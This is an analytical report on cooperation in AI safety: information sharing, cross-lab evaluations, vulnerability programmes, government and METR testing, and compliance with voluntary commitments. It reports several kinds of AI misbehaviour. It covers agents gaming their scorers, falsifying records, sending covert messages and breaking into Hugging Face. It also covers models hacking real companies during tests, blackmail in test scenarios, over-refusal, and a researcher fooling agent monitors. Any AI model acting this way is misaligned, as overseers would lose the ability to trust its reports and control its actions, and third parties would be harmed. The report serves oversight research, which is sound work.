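AI developers rarely disclose how many warnings they exchange, so it is hard to tell whether fear of the law keeps them from sharing more. The best-documented cases of safety cooperation are the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a joint search for software flaws. Nearly all the evidence comes from the participants, some of whom have disclosed much more than others.

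### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what information the members could exchange, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In March 2025, all six companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

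The Forum has described only in outline how members warn each other. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. The agreement lets members exchange material that would be too dangerous to publish. For example, if one company discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a deadly virus, it can now send the prompt to the other five, which can try it on their own models and block it before an attacker finds it.

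The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. They may also use it to create training data that fixes a known safety problem. That permission could be hard to police, because safety training often improves the product too. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

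The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides from NIST's 2026 workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that companies would share less if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. That is plausible, but under this arrangement six competitors may know about a near-miss that no government has heard of.

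In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and cybersecurity that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

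Outsiders therefore cannot check how many warnings members sent, how quickly the recipients acted or whether any warning prevented an attack. One company might supply most of the warnings while the others use them and share few of their own. The Forum could publish yearly warning totals and typical repair times without helping attackers.

Even a total would need explanation, because members also use the Forum for a purpose with obvious commercial value. They exchange information to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Detecting this copying is partly a safety matter, because it can produce a capable model without the original's safeguards. But US officials reportedly estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

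Some of the sharing would have happened without the agreement, since companies already published jailbreaks and the Forum already passed on warnings. The agreement probably matters most for secret information, which outsiders are least able to assess. SpaceXAI, Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on the members' models can try it on the non-members' models, so leaving these companies out weakens the protection for everyone. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier developers.

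### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each ran its tests through the other's API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quoted passages of Claude's reasoning in its results.

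*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise, in which its researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. One version of Claude played the user in thousands of invented situations, and another scored the tested model's behaviour. Among other things, the researchers checked whether the models would help with crimes, flatter users or try to avoid being shut down, and whether they could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing.

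GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. They gave advice on making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were even more cautious. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear, and every model sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

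o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse requests in about 4% of these extreme situations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. When Anthropic used a different automated tester that made many short attempts to obtain harmful answers, o3 did no better than the Claude models, so the ranking depended on the test even when the same company designed both tests.

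OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini, but grading errors explained most of the gap on one main test |
| Avoiding invented facts, without web access | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and invented more |
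| Avoiding deception in 13 difficult situations, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

The Claude models refused to explain how to do something harmful, but sometimes answered when the tester asked how people had done it in the past. This worked less often on o3. The result on invented facts mostly reflects how willing each model was to guess. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

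Neither company named a dangerous flaw that it learned about only from the other. OpenAI had already seen its reasoning models' strengths in its own tests, and the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was working on. The less familiar findings came from unusual scenarios, such as models reporting wrongdoing to journalists. Anthropic said it gained new evidence about how well its models resist attacks and follow instructions, and found ways to improve its own tests.

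This modestly supports the idea that rivals can find problems in each other's models that the developers missed. The public arguably learned more than the companies did, since few customers would have known how readily GPT-4.1 helped with a simulated attack. A competitor has an unusually strong motive to find such a result, but also a motive to exaggerate it. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

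Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude, and OpenAI found many of its prompts by attacking its own models. Tests like these tend to be harder for the company's own models than for a rival's. But Anthropic's testing software suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of conversations.

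The companies could have run many of these tests as ordinary customers. Cooperation gave them access without some of the filters and a chance to correct each other's mistakes. The tests came too late to affect any model's release, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared on 27 August. Tests of unreleased models could prevent more harm, but they would reveal more to a competitor.

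A second round of testing may not change this. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement that year. According to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, it would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither could have kept the other's data. It was unclear whether they had concluded the deal, though Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way. The companies have apparently not published any new results.

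Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because organising them takes so much work. They preferred publishing the tests so that anyone could run them, including developers and outside researchers who had no part in the 2025 exercise. But a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making it much safer. Exchanging tests privately partly avoids this problem.

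### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

The launch partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

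Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can see few of these discoveries, because a company can repair its own product without announcing the flaw.

The public record covers a separate part of the project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software. This software is free for anyone to use and change, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's public figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

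| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Over this period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Some of these reports are mistaken or concern minor flaws, so the urgent backlog is smaller.

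VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), puts the number of repairs much lower. Only 217 flaws had the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reports these figures. The review counted just 15 newly fixed entries between early September and early November.

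Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts. The figure of 629 includes the 217 and every other reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs, although many users may not have installed them. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, though he runs a small AI scanning project himself.

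#### Are the reported flaws real?

Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real. That rate includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix, and it may not hold for the unreviewed ones.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Results from one project are not enough to establish an error rate for thousands of reports, but they show how AI can move work from the company that finds possible flaws to the volunteers who must check them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send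 reports more slowly.

Despite these problems, outsiders can check more of Glasswing's work than of the Forum's. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding, which is a code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the record is unchanged. The Forum could do the same with warnings about jailbreaks, revealing each warning once the attack no longer works.

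#### Who gets the head start?

Restricting access to a model lowers misuse only while attackers lack an equally good tool and defenders use the time to make repairs. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. That may be long enough for a large company that can fix its own code, but it is much too short for open-source maintainers at the pace they made repairs between May and November.

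Early access also has commercial value. A security company with the model can find flaws that its competitors miss, and a bank can repair its systems while other banks wait. Anthropic chooses the partners, so it has some influence over who gains these advantages. Several of the partners are already among the world's largest technology companies.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in water, power and healthcare, sectors with few members in the first group, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. A security executive quoted by SC Media still described everyone else as "outside the club". Some outsiders benefit anyway, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

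The partnership also creates a new risk of theft. A cybersecurity professor warned in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to spies and criminals. Adding partners spreads the benefits more widely but gives thieves more places to steal from.

#### What would have happened without Glasswing?

The effect on risk depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with Mythos Preview. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers would have had it at the same time as defenders. If it had kept the model entirely private, many flaws would probably have stayed hidden until another company built something similar.

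The clearest evidence that Mythos Preview made a difference comes from Mozilla. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold increase is hard to explain by effort alone.

Others would have found some of the flaws anyway. In June, VulnCheck identified several that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them, and another company had already found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A rise of more than 1,600 in the ledger's duplicates does not show that anyone else found those flaws first, though VulnCheck later treated it as further evidence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself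 recorded more than once.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, but the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that maintainers left unpatched.

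### Gold Eagle

The US government set up its own partnership for flaws that AI discovers. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in June. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Gold Eagle is meant to help federal agencies, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure find and fix these flaws.

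A clearinghouse could coordinate reports of software flaws from different AI companies, which Glasswing cannot do. Suppose three companies find the same flaw in software that runs power stations. Without coordination, the maintainer has to work out that the three reports describe one flaw, and the power companies may hear nothing. A clearinghouse could merge the reports, decide which repair is most urgent and warn the power companies. It could also warn infrastructure companies that Anthropic has not chosen as partners.

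Little public evidence yet shows how much Gold Eagle has done. AI companies could already warn the government voluntarily, so Gold Eagle's value depends on whether it speeds up warnings or gets them to organisations that would otherwise have missed them. It will not relieve the backlog of repairs in open-source software unless somebody also pays for them. The groups it is meant to help do not explicitly include volunteer maintainers or foreign operators, who often depend on the same software.

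Defenders outside these partnerships may need tools as well as warnings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, defenders contained the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nvidia cited this when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance later that month with Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and others, who promised to build and share open security tools. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people need chips to run them, but the incident shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model immediately and cannot wait to be admitted to a company's programme. Attackers can download the same models, so open tools give defenders no head start.

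## Case reports: testing by governments and independent evaluators

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, customers were already using those models. Government testers and independent evaluators often get access earlier, and they don't sell competing products. But no US federal law requires developers to give them access, so they usually work on terms the developer has accepted.

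### How a testing agreement works

The partners have to settle when the tester gets the model, what the tester can see, who chooses the tests, who may publish the results and what happens if the results are bad.

CAISI tests models before release and can continue testing them afterwards. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. A weapons specialist can therefore ask a model questions that are too secret to send to a company. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements included no results from CAISI's earlier evaluations. CAISI can report a bad result to the company and other agencies, but it cannot stop a release and relies on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

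The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also depends on voluntary access, does similar work. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step cyber operations.

President Trump added a second American system on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order on voluntary review of AI models before release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to it before the first outside users, known as trusted partners, receive the model.

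The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside work, assess the models first. These centres would not need developers' money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

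The White House finalised the testing framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model for them, but it does not justify hiding the starting date or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

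### What happens after a bad result

Tests before release have sometimes led to fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take over a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That year Anthropic also gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found so much deception that it advised Anthropic against using that version, even internally. Anthropic said it had largely solved the problem in the version it released.

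Both companies accepted the findings, but Anthropic did not in a June 2026 case. About two weeks after the executive order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and that Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it ended public access worldwide.

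On 26 June the government allowed about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then the pressure had led Anthropic to add a safeguard against the jailbreak, but the controls had also cut off every ordinary customer for about two weeks.

Two products came off the market because of a report from Amazon, which is both Anthropic's investor and its competitor, although nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify this. The jailbreak was real, and Jassy's warning may have been sincere. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. A developer that expects such demands has less reason to tell the government about a weakness. Anthropic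 is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make the next decision more predictable.

Later in June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI had not planned any restriction. Developers therefore take part in a voluntary system knowing that the government may use other powers if they refuse.

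### METR and the models that nobody releases

Developers often use their strongest models internally long before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Reviews tied to a release can miss these models. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has tried to cover internal models by assessing whole companies instead.

METR ran its first assessment of this kind from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could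 not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company tried hard to shut it down.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can usually read a model's reasoning. An outsider with only ordinary access to a model could not have learned either fact.

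METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In March METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised the report. In May METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text in response. These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, but there is no sign that they changed a model.

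In October METR reviewed a later report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. If so, the conclusion could stop holding as soon as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as agreeing that the risk was low but questioning the method.

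### The Hugging Face incident

METR published its warning about rogue deployments in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had evaluated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. But most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before release would not have covered that model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several missed chances to prevent the attack. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, which they were not supposed to do. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but its leaders did not know about the messages. The tests resumed after the team repaired the system. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging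 Face. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Better sharing between companies could not have made up for OpenAI's failure to pass the May warning to the right people internally.

Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI responded quickly once it knew, but its agents had been active inside its own network for much of the week before. OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner if Hugging Face had been able to send details of the attack to every frontier developer through a private channel.

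The two companies then investigated together. OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security staff access to models with stronger cyber abilities and contributed to the company's account of the attack. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what had happened. Early reports still contained mistakes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which outside organisations had been involved. These corrections don't justify waiting longer next time, because other companies needed the warning before anyone could have known every detail.

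OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold, and began to require monitoring for tests of its more capable models. It decided on these measures itself, though it had already consulted outside investigators.

#### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August, instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had put the data together and let them run more experiments, and then to give them more complete records.

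The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many agents had impossible tasks and worked together to trick the software that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

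OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted that the investigators covered only a short period. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

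The independent investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about why managers missed the warnings in May. The public has only OpenAI's account of that, and of what in training caused the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says it had rewarded earlier models for similar kinds of cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour. METR has since called for independent investigations of such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outsiders could search the training data and, in more thorough investigations, remove some of it to see whether the behaviour changes.

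### When a testing partner makes the mistake

Partnerships can also cause accidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with one of its testing partners, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case.

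The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

Two organisations can make a test safer by checking each other's work. If each has a 10% chance of missing an open internet connection and they check independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. But if each assumes that the other has checked, neither will check. A testing contract should therefore name the person who confirms that the environment is closed, and preferably a second person at the other organisation.

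A partner's mistake also gives the developer a convenient explanation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that letter, according to a critic's list reproduced by Mowshowitz. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they kept attacking when the evidence suggested the companies were real.

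Testing can also go wrong when a company does it alone. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests itself, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta has disclosed a case in which a model got beyond its test environment. But testing with an outside partner adds another set of computers, staff and assumptions, and it often uses models with fewer safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the company

After these incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company for longer. In September Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating its four cases, and left open the possibility of further work. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing, Altman promised that OpenAI would also expand access. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to its statement in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends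 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

OpenAI issued that statement because it had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

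Balesni, who had helped investigate the attack, wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

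OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

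Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rules they allegedly broke. Companies need to protect secrets, and a good safety researcher can mishandle them. But evaluators depend on employees to explain confusing records and suggest where to look. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, they may answer only the questions they have to. Companies could reduce this risk by giving each employee who works with an evaluator a written list of what they may share.

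### Independence and access

METR has tried to stay independent by refusing payment from AI companies. METR says it relies on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include charitable foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It received an early grant of about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

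METR does accept free credits for using the companies' models, and it used roughly $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation alone. The credits are less of a problem than a fee would be, because METR cannot spend them on salaries, but the same research would be hard to do without them.

Critics also point to personal ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once lived and worked with Amodei. These ties are a good reason for METR to disclose conflicts of interest, as it says it does. But METR has twice found Anthropic's arguments inadequate this year, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do.

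A developer's power to refuse access is a more serious threat. METR admits that while writing about the Hugging Face incident, it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. This affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, although it stands by its conclusions. Donors cannot remove that pressure, because only the developer can provide access.

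METR's recent work shows how much the terms can vary:

| METR's work in 2026 | What it concluded | What companies kept from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four developers, February–March | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not protect a large one | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Agents coordinated the attack to learn how to cheat on a test | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
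| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's case was inadequate | Examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker |
| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, autumn | AI progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help | Analysis of possible bottlenecks and some key findings about risk |

The last study may matter most to governments, since faster research leaves them less time to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. One solution would be to show the full version to a government tester, which could check whether the public summary is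 fair.

A legal duty could weaken a developer's power to refuse. A draft bill that two members of Congress released in June would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's rules. But if developers could still choose their auditors, they might avoid the strictest ones.

Government testers have a different problem with independence. CAISI has no permanent legal basis and has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares to take the job but lost it after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In November, staff at CAISI,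 now called CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The request raised concerns about the unit's independence.

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. A government that rejects them because of those ties will depend more on what developers choose to explain. It could instead hire them, require them to sell their shares, as Burns did, and keep them away from decisions about their former employers for a time. CAISI's staff should have gained useful experience from more than 40 evaluations, but the government will benefit from it only if they stay.

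Governments can also come to depend on the same few evaluators as the companies. METR has assessed four of the leading developers, advises the European AI Office and partners with the British institute that helps fund it. At least one government unit can use METR's software for running tests. These ties spread scarce expertise quickly, but if METR overlooked a kind of deception, several companies and governments might all miss it. Government testers would provide a better check if they designed some of their own tests and did not share them with METR until they had the results.

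## Compliance studies: are joint safety commitments kept?

Developers often promise safety measures jointly and in public, so outsiders can compare what the companies signed with what they did. In the first major set of promises, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their own models for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks and protect their models from theft, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

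### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

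The average was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The results varied even more between promises:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
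| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Red-team for every risk that the commitment names | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell, such as reporting what a model can do, which is partly advertising. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%.) Their next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

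These scores may understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and publishing details of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Companies also have their own reasons to protect their weights, since theft would hurt them, so the score for weight security, which was the lowest, may understate actual practice the most.

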